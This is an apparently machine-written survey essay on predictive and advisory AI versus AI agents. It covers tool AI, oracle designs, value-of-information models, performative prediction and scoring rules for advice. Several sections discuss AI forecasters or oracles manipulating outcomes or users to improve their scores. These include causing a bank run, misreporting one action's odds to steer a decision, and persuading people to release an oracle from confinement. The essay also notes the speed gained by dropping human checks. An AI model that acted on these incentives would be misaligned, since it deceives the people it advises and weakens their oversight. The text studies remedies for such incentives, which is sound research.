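# Predictive AI systems as aids to decisions, and the choice between them and AI agents

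## Systems that predict, systems that advise and systems that act

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can help with a decision by estimating what is true or what will happen, by recommending what to do, or by carrying out the action itself. Most software so far has left the action to a person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that large technology companies have sped up their work since 2023 on AI agents, which also carry out the action. People working in AI safety and policy disagree about whether developers should build agents or keep to systems that predict and advise. The answer depends partly on how much a good prediction helps a person decide, and partly on what people gain and risk by letting the system act.

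One program estimates that a driver who takes the ring road has a 70% chance of getting to work before nine. The driver weighs this against whatever else matters that morning and picks a road. Another program compares the roads and recommends one, but the driver still steers and may ignore the advice. In a self-driving car, the passenger names a destination, and the software picks the road, steers and brakes.

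The program that estimates travel times is a predictor, a system whose only output is an estimate of what is true or what will happen, usually a probability. The program that recommends a road is an advisory system, which predicts, explains or recommends and leaves the decision and the action to a person. The software in the self-driving car is an agent, which chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, with a person approving few or none of the individual steps. These categories do not depend on how capable a system is, and an advisory system may plan routes far better than any driver.

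People judge a predictor largely by its calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the travel program is well calibrated, the driver arrives before nine on about 70% of the mornings for which it gave a 70% chance. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. If the overall long-run rate is 70%, a program that gave 70% every morning and for every road would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't help the driver choose a road. Calibration is also harder to check when the driver chooses between roads, because the driver never learns how long the other road would have taken.

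### Karnofsky's tool and agent

Holden Karnofsky (2012) drew the best-known version of the distinction between AI that advises and AI that acts in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, credits him with naming the alternative "tool AI".

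Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change some settings and look at another. Karnofsky generalised this into two short sets of instructions, one for a tool AI and one for an agent. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, based on an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool AI summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and which other actions would also give high values of P.

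Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had gone over the same idea in program code a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, was defending the institute's work. Karnofsky began with a program of two lines, in which a function takes the data and a hypothetical action and predicts the outcome, and the program prints the prediction. His later version puts a loop around that function. For every possible action *a* the program predicts the outcome *f(a, D)*, scores it with a function *U* built from what the user asked for, and keeps the action with the highest score so far. When the loop ends, the program holds

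A = argmax over *a* of *U(f(a, D))*,

that is, the action whose predicted outcome scores highest, and its last line reports A. The two-line version is a predictor and the version with the loop is an advisory system. A last line that executed A would make it an agent. The same predicting function sits inside all of them, and Karnofsky thought that it was the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

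Karnofsky thought a programmer could set the second step either way because the calculation ends before anything happens in the world. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can instruct the software to display the result instead of executing it. He held that this separation is possible in most or all modern software. Watson, the question-answering system that played the quiz show Jeopardy!, spoke its answers on the show, but it could also list its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence as such involves considering actions and scoring them before executing any.

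The same separation makes it easy to turn a tool AI of this design into an agent, so it stays a tool only as long as nobody with access to it adds code to carry out its answers. Tallinn pointed out that a trivial "master" program, which repeatedly queries the predictor and carries out the answers, would be enough to make it a powerful agent. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably, though not definitely, as easy as it sounded. But he replied that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the car to it, and he thought no reasonable person would find that easy or tempting. Companies have since built self-driving cars, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a Waymo vehicle as an example of an existing agentic system.

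Another objection concerns the report itself. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong considered a tool AI far more intelligent than its users. Its best plan for a large goal would probably be a long series of small steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or typing certain commands, and people could judge the plan only through the system's own summary of it. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise was nearly the whole of the problem. If programmers score summaries by how people react to them, a bad plan with an attractive summary can come out on top. One commenter answered that Karnofsky had a more transparent and much less powerful system in mind, and for a route on a map the objection has little force, since the driver can look at the map. It grows with the distance between what the system can work out and what the user can check. (Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute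 also replied that tool AI has safety problems much like those of agents, and Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would be the more capable and valuable systems.)

Karnofsky later gave up part of his claim. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written after he moved to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He also thought that reinforcement learning and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its results. He still saw some potential in tools, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. A network that has learned to turn a situation straight into an action may not follow his two steps,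 because it need not contain a separate calculation that a programmer could cut off and display.

### How a tool AI differs from an oracle

An older proposal is the Oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The definition restricts only the system's outputs, so an oracle may be extremely capable and may have goals.

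Karnofsky found two descriptions of an oracle AI in earlier discussions. In one, the AI has goals hostile to people, who hold it captive and try to force answers out of it. In the other, its designers have given it a goal that makes it answer helpfully, and he thought giving it such a goal might be as hard as building a safe agent. In both, the AI has a utility function, a lasting measure of how good each outcome is, which it works to increase. A tool AI in his sense has no utility function. It scores options by whatever measure its instructions for that question specify, displays the scores and stops. He therefore saw no reason to expect a tool AI to deceive people intentionally, though he did expect it to make mistakes, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong option first.

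These kinds of system are harder to tell apart in practice. In 2011 Karnofsky still thought of his own system as a form of oracle, and a user who sees only the answers could hardly tell which kind of system produced them. Tallinn doubted that anyone could easily separate systems without goals from other systems, because a system built to answer questions may in effect maximize the probability that its answer is true. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues address the same difficulty with Scientist AI, their design for a predictor that explains the world and has no goals of its own.

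### Agency as a matter of degree

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions. The broadest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a system built on a language model as an agent only if it works in a loop, so that it can try something, take in the result and adapt.

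Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions: autonomy (how far a system acts without outside direction, graded from none to full), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of things it can do). According to *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025), OpenAI similarly describes "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in changing environments with limited direct supervision.

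Efficacy is the dimension that separates advice from action most clearly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes market transactions worth millions of dollars. They grade efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment in which it has them:

| Effect within the environment | Simulated | Through people | Physical |
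|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the middle column, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output, decide and act. Advisory systems belong there, and their grades are above zero. An advisory system whose recommendations people always followed would reach 4, the same grade as a machine that directly has intermediate effects on physical things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as rules of thumb, and the exact values matter little. But the grades show that a system can still have influence after losing its power to act, and how much depends on the people who receive its advice.

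### Training, scaffold and permissions

Whether a language model is a predictor or an agent is confusing because people often fail to distinguish between how developers trained the model, what program they put around it, and what they allow that program to do.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train it further on human ratings and on rewards for completed tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input text into an output text. The output is still text, so the output "turn left" does not by itself turn a car. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes such a model as a stateless inference engine, meaning that the model alone keeps nothing from one call to the next.

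A scaffold is ordinary program code around a model. It controls when the model is called and what happens to its output. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, executes an action, observes the result and repeats. Many writers now call this code a "harness". Some use "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for what runs afterwards, but in practice the two overlap, and *SIA* (2026) treats the words as equivalent.

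Suppose a scaffold connects a language model to a car's navigation. The scaffold sends the model the destination and a list of available commands. The model's output contains one of those commands in a format the scaffold can recognise. The scaffold extracts the command, passes it to the car, reads the new position and includes it in the next prompt. The model began as a text predictor and is now part of an agent, though its weights have not changed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the division of labour: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." Karnofsky's last line, report or execute, is now in the scaffold instead of the model.

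Tool use works through the same mechanism. The model calls outside software such as search, code execution or a browser, and the scaffold parses the call, runs the software and returns the result to the model as new input. Despite the name, tool use has little to do with tool AI. A forecasting system that searches the news before giving a probability is still a predictor, because its only output is the estimate. Karnofsky allowed his tool AI a fixed, safe set of simple actions for collecting data. A browser that can also submit forms and make purchases lets a system do more than collect data and predict.

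The scaffold also changes how well a system performs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected reported results on software tasks for OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which scored 23.2% in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. With the scaffold held fixed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% and the newer Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2%. These models are now old and the figures come from separate reports, so the sizes of the differences matter less than the general point that a score depends on both the model and the scaffold. On behaviour, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues, from evidence it describes as preliminary, that a model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to what an agent built on that model does, because the agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs and interacts with its surroundings.

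Permissions set what the combined system may do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes how much human involvement a system requires from what it can accomplish with its data and tools. Developers can change one without the other. The navigation agent might control every function of the car but need approval before each turn, or control only the radio and need no approval. Approval checkpoints in the scaffold determine how much human involvement is required. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends limiting what an agent can do by leaving out a dangerous tool rather than checking each use of it, so that the agent has no such command to call. This works only if no remaining tool can do the same job. An agent without a tool for writing files, for example, can still write them if it has a general command line.

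Human involvement does not settle whether a system is an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that human intervention does not always mean a system is not an agent, and that a takeover button does not prove somebody is in control. If a driver takes every turn a navigation system recommends without looking, a nominally advisory system is functioning almost as an agent.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice between these designs. Theory and formal argument can establish what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a real system meets them. Researchers have to observe people making decisions to learn whether machine predictions improve them, and the results may depend heavily on the task and on how people receive the prediction. Experiments on language models show what particular models did in particular scaffolds, and the results quickly become outdated.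 Surveys and usage records measure what people want and what they already delegate, which may differ from what serves them well. The incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence of what can happen when agents have real permissions, but a handful of disclosed cases cannot show how often such incidents occur.

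## What a prediction is worth to someone who must decide

Economists and statisticians measure the usefulness of a forecast by the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out on average with the forecast than without it. Let *a* be an action, *Y* the uncertain outcome, *s* the forecast, and *u(a, Y)* a measure of how good the result is. Then

value of the forecast = E[max over *a* of E(*u(a, Y)* | *s*)] − max over *a* of E(*u(a, Y)*),

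where E stands for an average over whatever the person does not know. The part before the minus sign describes someone who sees the forecast and then picks the best action for it. The part after it describes someone who has to settle on one action without a forecast. If *u* is in money, the difference is also the most that the person should pay for the forecast. It is never negative for someone who makes the best use of the forecast, because that person can always ignore it.

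### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have long used a simple version of this calculation called the cost-loss model. In *Predictability and economic value*, David Richardson of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts describes a person who will lose an amount L if bad weather comes, unless they have paid a smaller amount C for protection beforehand. They pay C even if the bad weather never comes.

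Suppose a fruit grower can cover the trees for 20 a night. Frost comes on 30% of nights and does 100 of damage to uncovered trees. Never covering them therefore costs 30 a night on average, which is more than 20, so a grower without a forecast should cover them every night.

Suppose a forecast gives frost a probability of 0.6 on 40% of nights and 0.1 on the others. The overall rate is still 30%, since 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. A grower who covers the trees only on the 0.6 nights pays an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 a night for covering and loses an average of 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6 a night to frost on the other nights. The total is 14 a night, so the forecast is worth 6 a night. With a perfect forecast, the grower would cover the trees only on the 30% of nights with frost, at an average cost of 6 a night, so that forecast would be worth 14. The imperfect forecast is worth about 43% as much as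 a perfect one.

On a night when frost has probability *q*, covering the trees costs C and leaving them uncovered costs *q*L on average, so the grower should cover them whenever *q* is greater than C/L, which here is 0.2. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give an example in which protection costs a tenth of the loss, so a person should act on any probability above 10%. This is the right choice even though the person will often pay for protection that turns out to be unnecessary.

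The same forecast has a different value for growers with different costs:

| Cost of covering | Average cost without forecast | Average cost with forecast | Value of forecast | Share of a perfect forecast's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| 30 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 57% |
| 50 | 30 | 26 | 4 | 27% |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Richardson shows that the share is highest for a user whose C/L equals the long-run frequency of the event, which is 0.3 here. For that user, the share equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. In the example, a warning precedes 80% of the nights with frost and about 23% of the nights without it, so the share is about 57%.

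Real forecasts show the same unevenness. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of rain over the Northern Hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users whose C/L was around 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it gave no value to users whose C/L was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of many runs of the weather model, were worth more to every user and useful to a much wider range of them. The few studies of real users that Richardson lists all put C/L in the range where the yes-or-no forecast had no value: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

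An advisory system that only recommends covering the trees or leaving them uncovered has a threshold built in, and Richardson points out that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's costs. A predictor that gives a calibrated probability lets the grower choose the threshold.

It also means that a single accuracy score is a poor guide to what a forecast is worth to a particular person. For heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of days, the ensemble had a Brier skill score (based on the squared error of the stated probabilities) of only 0.06, yet the users who gained the most got around 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. The score was low because it equals the average value for users spread evenly over all values of C/L, and most of those hypothetical users had no use for forecasts of such a rare event. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that source A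 is at least as valuable as source B for every possible decision if and only if someone could reproduce B by adding random noise to A. For many pairs of forecasts, neither can be reproduced from the other in this way, so which one is better depends on the user.

### What makes a forecast useful

A forecast is worth something to a decision-maker only if it could change their choice. The grower who pays 5 to cover the crop does so whether the probability of frost is 0.1 or 0.6, so the forecast makes no difference.

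A prediction also has to arrive in time. If covering the trees takes six hours, the grower cannot use a warning that arrives an hour before the frost. Forecasts are usually less accurate for times further ahead, so people who need the most notice have to work with the least accurate forecasts.

People also have to believe the forecast enough to act on it. Suppose the grower stops covering the trees every night and relies on warnings, but heeds only half of them. A heeded warning costs 20 and an ignored one costs 60 on average, so nights with a warning cost 40 on average. The average over all nights is 0.4 × 40 + 6 = 22, which is worse than the 20 the grower paid without a forecast. The grower has to heed more than 62.5% of warnings to do better than the old routine. The rule that free information never hurts applies only if the person uses it well, and this grower gave up a crude routine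 that worked and then ignored half the warnings.

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) notes that people sometimes prefer a human forecast to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Experiments with real people are needed to measure how often this happens and how much people lose by it. Communication alone can also matter a great deal. Nelson and Winter (1960) concluded in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable, without any gain in skill, by presenting them to users in a better form.

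Finally, the person needs to know what each action would cause. The grower needs only one probability because covering the trees has no effect on the weather, and because the grower already knows what covering does. In many other decisions, the action changes the probability of the event.

### "What will happen" and "what if I do X"

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents these infections, which would otherwise always occur. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no probability the forecaster could publish would be correct.

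The forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting what would happen under each option, saying that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements are true whatever the officials do, and together they give the officials the information they need. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change forecasts in this way when it gives future temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. Karnofsky's tool AI is likewise built around a function, *f(a, D)*, that predicts the outcome of a hypothetical action *a*.

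Such a conditional forecast is safe from its own influence only if it affects the outcome solely through the action and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when both conditions hold. They can easily fail. If the published warning frightens people into staying at home, infections may stay low without any order from officials, and the forecast for "no distancing" turns out wrong. A hidden common cause creates a different problem. If doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients, a system that learns from the records may correctly predict that patients who get the drug often die, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the drug kills them.

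Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. If officials order distancing, nobody finds out whether the forecast for no distancing was right, just as a driver who takes one road can't check the forecast for the other.

### Better prediction or more capacity to act

Many public programmes use predictions to decide whom to help. More than half of US public schools have early warning systems that predict which pupils will drop out, so that counsellors can concentrate on them. But the pupil most likely to drop out may not be the one whom counselling would help most. Ideally the school would predict the effect of counselling on each pupil, which is the difference between how the pupil would do with it and without it.

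Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked how much better prediction is worth in such a programme compared with simply helping more people. In his model a planner can help at most a fraction α of the population. Each person has features *x* and would gain an amount *w* from help. The planner predicts *w* from *x* and helps the people with the highest predictions. With the same money, the planner could either improve the predictor or raise α, for example by hiring more counsellors. Perdomo defines the prediction-access ratio as

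(extra welfare from slightly wider access) ÷ (extra welfare from slightly better prediction).

The planner multiplies this ratio by the marginal cost of better prediction and divides by the marginal cost of wider access. If the result is above 1, wider access is the better use of the money.

When the gains follow a normal distribution and a linear regression model, the ratio is γ/α, where γ² is the fraction of the variation in gains that the predictor explains. Suppose a school can counsel 5% of its pupils and has a weak predictor that explains 4% of the variation. Then α is 0.05, γ is 0.2, and the ratio is 4. The school should hire counsellors unless widening access costs more than four times as much as the comparable improvement in prediction. If the outcome is all-or-nothing, such as whether someone finds a job, a different formula applies, and the same figures give a ratio of about 22.

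If most people would gain from help, helping two people is usually better than working hard to find the one who would gain more, even when the predictor is poor. Each additional place helps somebody directly, while better prediction only improves the choice of whom to help.

Perdomo limits the result to help that benefits most people, such as tutoring, vaccination or cash transfers. It does not cover an invasive medical examination, where a good predictor also helps find the people whom the examination would harm. The planner has to know the costs and estimate the effect of help on each person, which is difficult in practice. The ratio also falls as access widens. Perdomo's model does not include AI agents, since its extra capacity consists of things like more counsellors. But it does show that people can have enough prediction and too little ability to act on it, and that a more accurate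 advisory system will then not help them much.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The cost-loss model assumes that the forecast does not affect whether frost comes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. A performative prediction changes the outcome it is about once people learn of it. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices can have similar effects.

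Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability of a bank run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. If the forecast is below 0.5, most depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.3. If it is 0.5 or higher, many of them hurry to the bank and the probability is 0.95. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.95 would therefore both be accurate, and anyone who checked the system's calibration would find no fault with either.

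They do not get the same score, however. A common measure is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The expected log loss of an accurate forecast *p* is

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is about 0.61 for 0.3 and about 0.20 for 0.95. The run is nearly certain after the forecast of 0.95, and near-certain events are easy to predict. If the developers reward the system for its accuracy after publication, it gets a better score by causing the run. It would not have to make a false statement to do this, and it would not need any goal concerning banks.

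A system may even get its best score with an inaccurate forecast. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the following numbers fit their formula. An event's probability is 0.7 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.75 is accurate, because 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.83, which raises the event's probability to only 0.77. The higher forecast scores better because a small exaggeration above 0.75 barely reduces accuracy and makes the event a little more predictable.

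Strictly proper scoring rules, such as log loss and squared error, give a forecaster the best expected score only for reporting its real belief, provided that the forecast does not influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the forecast does have influence, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities it brings about, except perhaps at certainty. In 948 simulated random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. These were toy models, so the figure is at most a first indication of how large the error might be for real forecasts.

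Whether a real system would behave like this depends on its training. Training on past data cannot reward a system for influencing outcomes, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the problem could still arise. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Companies might keep using whichever systems have scored best, and so unintentionally select for influence. A system trained only on past data might also continue to pursue high scores when it is used where it can affect the outcome. Bengio and colleagues try to rule this out for Scientist AI by never rewarding it for the effects of its deployed answers.

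### Changing the score or the training

One possible remedy is a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no question, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes, if small changes in the forecast have limited effects. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. Even for yes-or-no questions, such a rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. It might penalize a small error heavily near a probability of two thirds and hardly at all near one half, so the system may learn to forecast badly near one half.

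Such a rule also leaves open which of several accurate forecasts the system will give. In the paper's version of the bank run, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate, and its rule would favour either the highest or the lowest. Designers who know that a run is bad could choose a rule that favours low numbers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts.

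Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecast by an estimate of the distance between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it. This removes the reward for making events predictable. In the newspaper example, 0.3 and 0.95 would both have a distance of zero, so the score would give the system no reason to prefer the run or to avoid it. The distance also cannot be estimated from a single event, such as one run or one calm week.

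Developers can also train the system to treat the effects of its last forecast as fixed. They publish a forecast, collect the outcomes, fit the system to those outcomes and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call a system performatively stable if this retraining no longer changes it. A stable system predicts as well as possible for the world its own predictions have created. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and people do not react too strongly to small changes in the system. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) removed the assumption about people's reactions for a broad class of learning algorithms, as long as the system may choose at random between several models.

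Retraining of this kind does not reward the system for choosing one accurate forecast over another, but the forecast it settles on can depend on where it starts. If the newspaper's system starts at 0.3, runs happen about 30% of the time and the forecast stays there. If it starts at 0.6, runs happen 95% of the time and the forecast moves to 0.95. A stable forecast therefore may not be good for depositors. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same doubt about predictors that shape events and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the outcomes.

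### Counterfactual oracles

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer, a design they call a counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is extremely intelligent, seeks reward and would manipulate its users into releasing it if doing so increased its reward.

The oracle writes its answer, and a random process then decides what to do with it. Most of the time the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the oracle against it. The reward is

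R = I × S(F, *o*),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *o* is the answer, F is the true value and S is a proper scoring rule. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, since the oracle receives no reward whenever there are readers. Its best policy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as a diagram of causes and effects, in which no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

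If depositors who see no forecast behave like depositors who see a low one, the newspaper's oracle would report a 0.3 probability of a run, and publishing that number would do no harm. At a weaker bank, the probability of a run might be 0.6 even without a forecast. The oracle has no incentive to cause a run there, but when the newspaper prints its forecast of 0.6, readers react by withdrawing their money, which raises the probability to 0.95.

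Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar error in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company made a fixed profit. If people saw the prediction, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network was scored on the erased predictions, so it learned to predict what companies would make when nobody knew the prediction. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on the ones people saw.

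*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future dangers hopes the answer will lead people to prevent them. An accurate account of what would happen without the warning can therefore be useful even if the dangers it describes never occur.

The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only when its answer is erased, and people have to go without an answer in those cases. An automatic process must be able to grade the answer, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate that process. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer has been erased. Users also must not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. If the original oracle predicted that they would, its answer would describe a world in which people had read the other oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*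 describes a variant that never erases a real answer, because the erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggested limiting an oracle to a short list of harmless answers, such as yes and no. This makes it much harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it from confinement, but a single published "yes" could still start a bank run.

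### Scoring advice about actions

A person choosing between actions can ask for a separate forecast of what would happen under each one. Hudson notes that this removes the influence described above, because a forecast usually affects the outcome through people's reactions to it. But the expert, human or AI, can now affect which action the person takes.

Hudson explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker wants a good outcome, which action 1 has a 50% chance of producing and action 2 has a 25% chance of producing. If the expert reports both numbers correctly, the decision maker takes action 1, and the expert's expected log score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If the expert instead claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes action 2. Because the expert reported action 2's chance accurately, the expected score is then 0.25 ln 0.25 +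 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56, which is better. Nobody discovers that the number for action 1 was false, because the decision maker doesn't take that action.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), such rules fail because the advice determines which outcome anyone gets to observe. The problem is worse if the expert also has its own interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that such an expert has a reason to misreport even if no one scores its forecasts, and develops scoring rules that counteract this incentive.

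The decision maker can restore honesty by choosing partly at random. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a forecaster has a strict incentive to forecast every action correctly only if each action has some chance of being taken. The false number for action 1 would then sometimes be checked against the actual outcome. Random choice works for two web pages but is a poor way to choose between two surgical operations, and Hudson doubts that people could commit to occasionally taking a very bad action. If the chance of taking it is tiny, training an AI system this way would also need an enormous amount of data.

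Hudson's own solution uses two or more predictors and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. An easily predictable outcome raises everyone's score equally, so no predictor gains from steering the decision towards it. Suppose one predictor claims 20% for action 1, and another correctly reports 50%. The decision maker goes by the more favourable report and takes action 1. The expected log scores are −0.92 for the false report and −0.69 for the correct one, so the false report scores 0.22 lower. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and gets correct forecasts for it. The basic proof assumes all predictors know the true probabilities, and the mechanism gives them only a weak incentive to be correct about actions that aren't taken. Experiments in a toy environment supported the idea, including with predictors that had previously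 learned to manipulate.

A decision maker can also ask an expert to recommend an action and pay the expert according to how well things turn out. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, works out which payments make the expert both recommend the best action and predict its result honestly. Paying only for the accuracy of the prediction does not work, because the expert can earn more by recommending a worse action whose result is easier to predict. Suppose the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest prediction earns 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad action.

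The payments that work amount to shares in the decision maker's project. Suppose a firm offers an expert shares that each pay a dollar for every unit of value the project produces. The expert wants the project to do well, and so recommends the action with the highest expected value. If the firm sells some shares at one dollar, more at two dollars, and so on, an expert who expects a value of seven keeps buying until the price passes seven dollars, which reveals the expected value to the firm. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the firm cannot learn more than this about the outcome, because any extra reward for correctly predicting, say, the risk of bankruptcy would give the expert a reason to recommend actions whose risks are easy to predict.

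Shares also require the decision maker to put a number on how good each outcome is. A firm can use its profits, but no such number exists for most personal and political decisions, and Hudson considers this a serious weakness when the adviser is an AI system. Training an AI adviser this way would reward it for what happens after people take its advice. Although it could not act itself, its training would push it towards something like the utility function that Karnofsky wanted a tool AI to do without. Hudson also warns that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or how honestly they report it. The adviser could then earn a high score for advice that made its users easier to satisfy.

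## Why systems that act are expected to outdo systems that advise

Gwern Branwen gave the best-known argument that people will not be content with advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he claims that agents will do more of what users want than tool AIs will. He also claims that agents will become more intelligent than tool AIs, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computation learns more. Some of his supporting arguments show that there is a benefit to taking people out of the work, while others show only that a system does better when it can choose what to look at.

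### Speed

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a machine does a fraction *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a machine works on a task for 50 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking the result. If the machine were ten times as fast, the whole process would take 15 minutes instead of 60, making it four times as fast. The checking would still take 10 minutes however fast the machine became, so the process could never be more than six times as fast.

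| Speed of machine | Minutes with check | Overall speed-up | Minutes without check | Further gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 60 | 1× | 50 | 1.2× |
| 2× | 35 | 1.7× | 25 | 1.4× |
| 10× | 15 | 4× | 5 | 3× |
| 100× | 10.5 | 5.7× | 0.5 | 21× |

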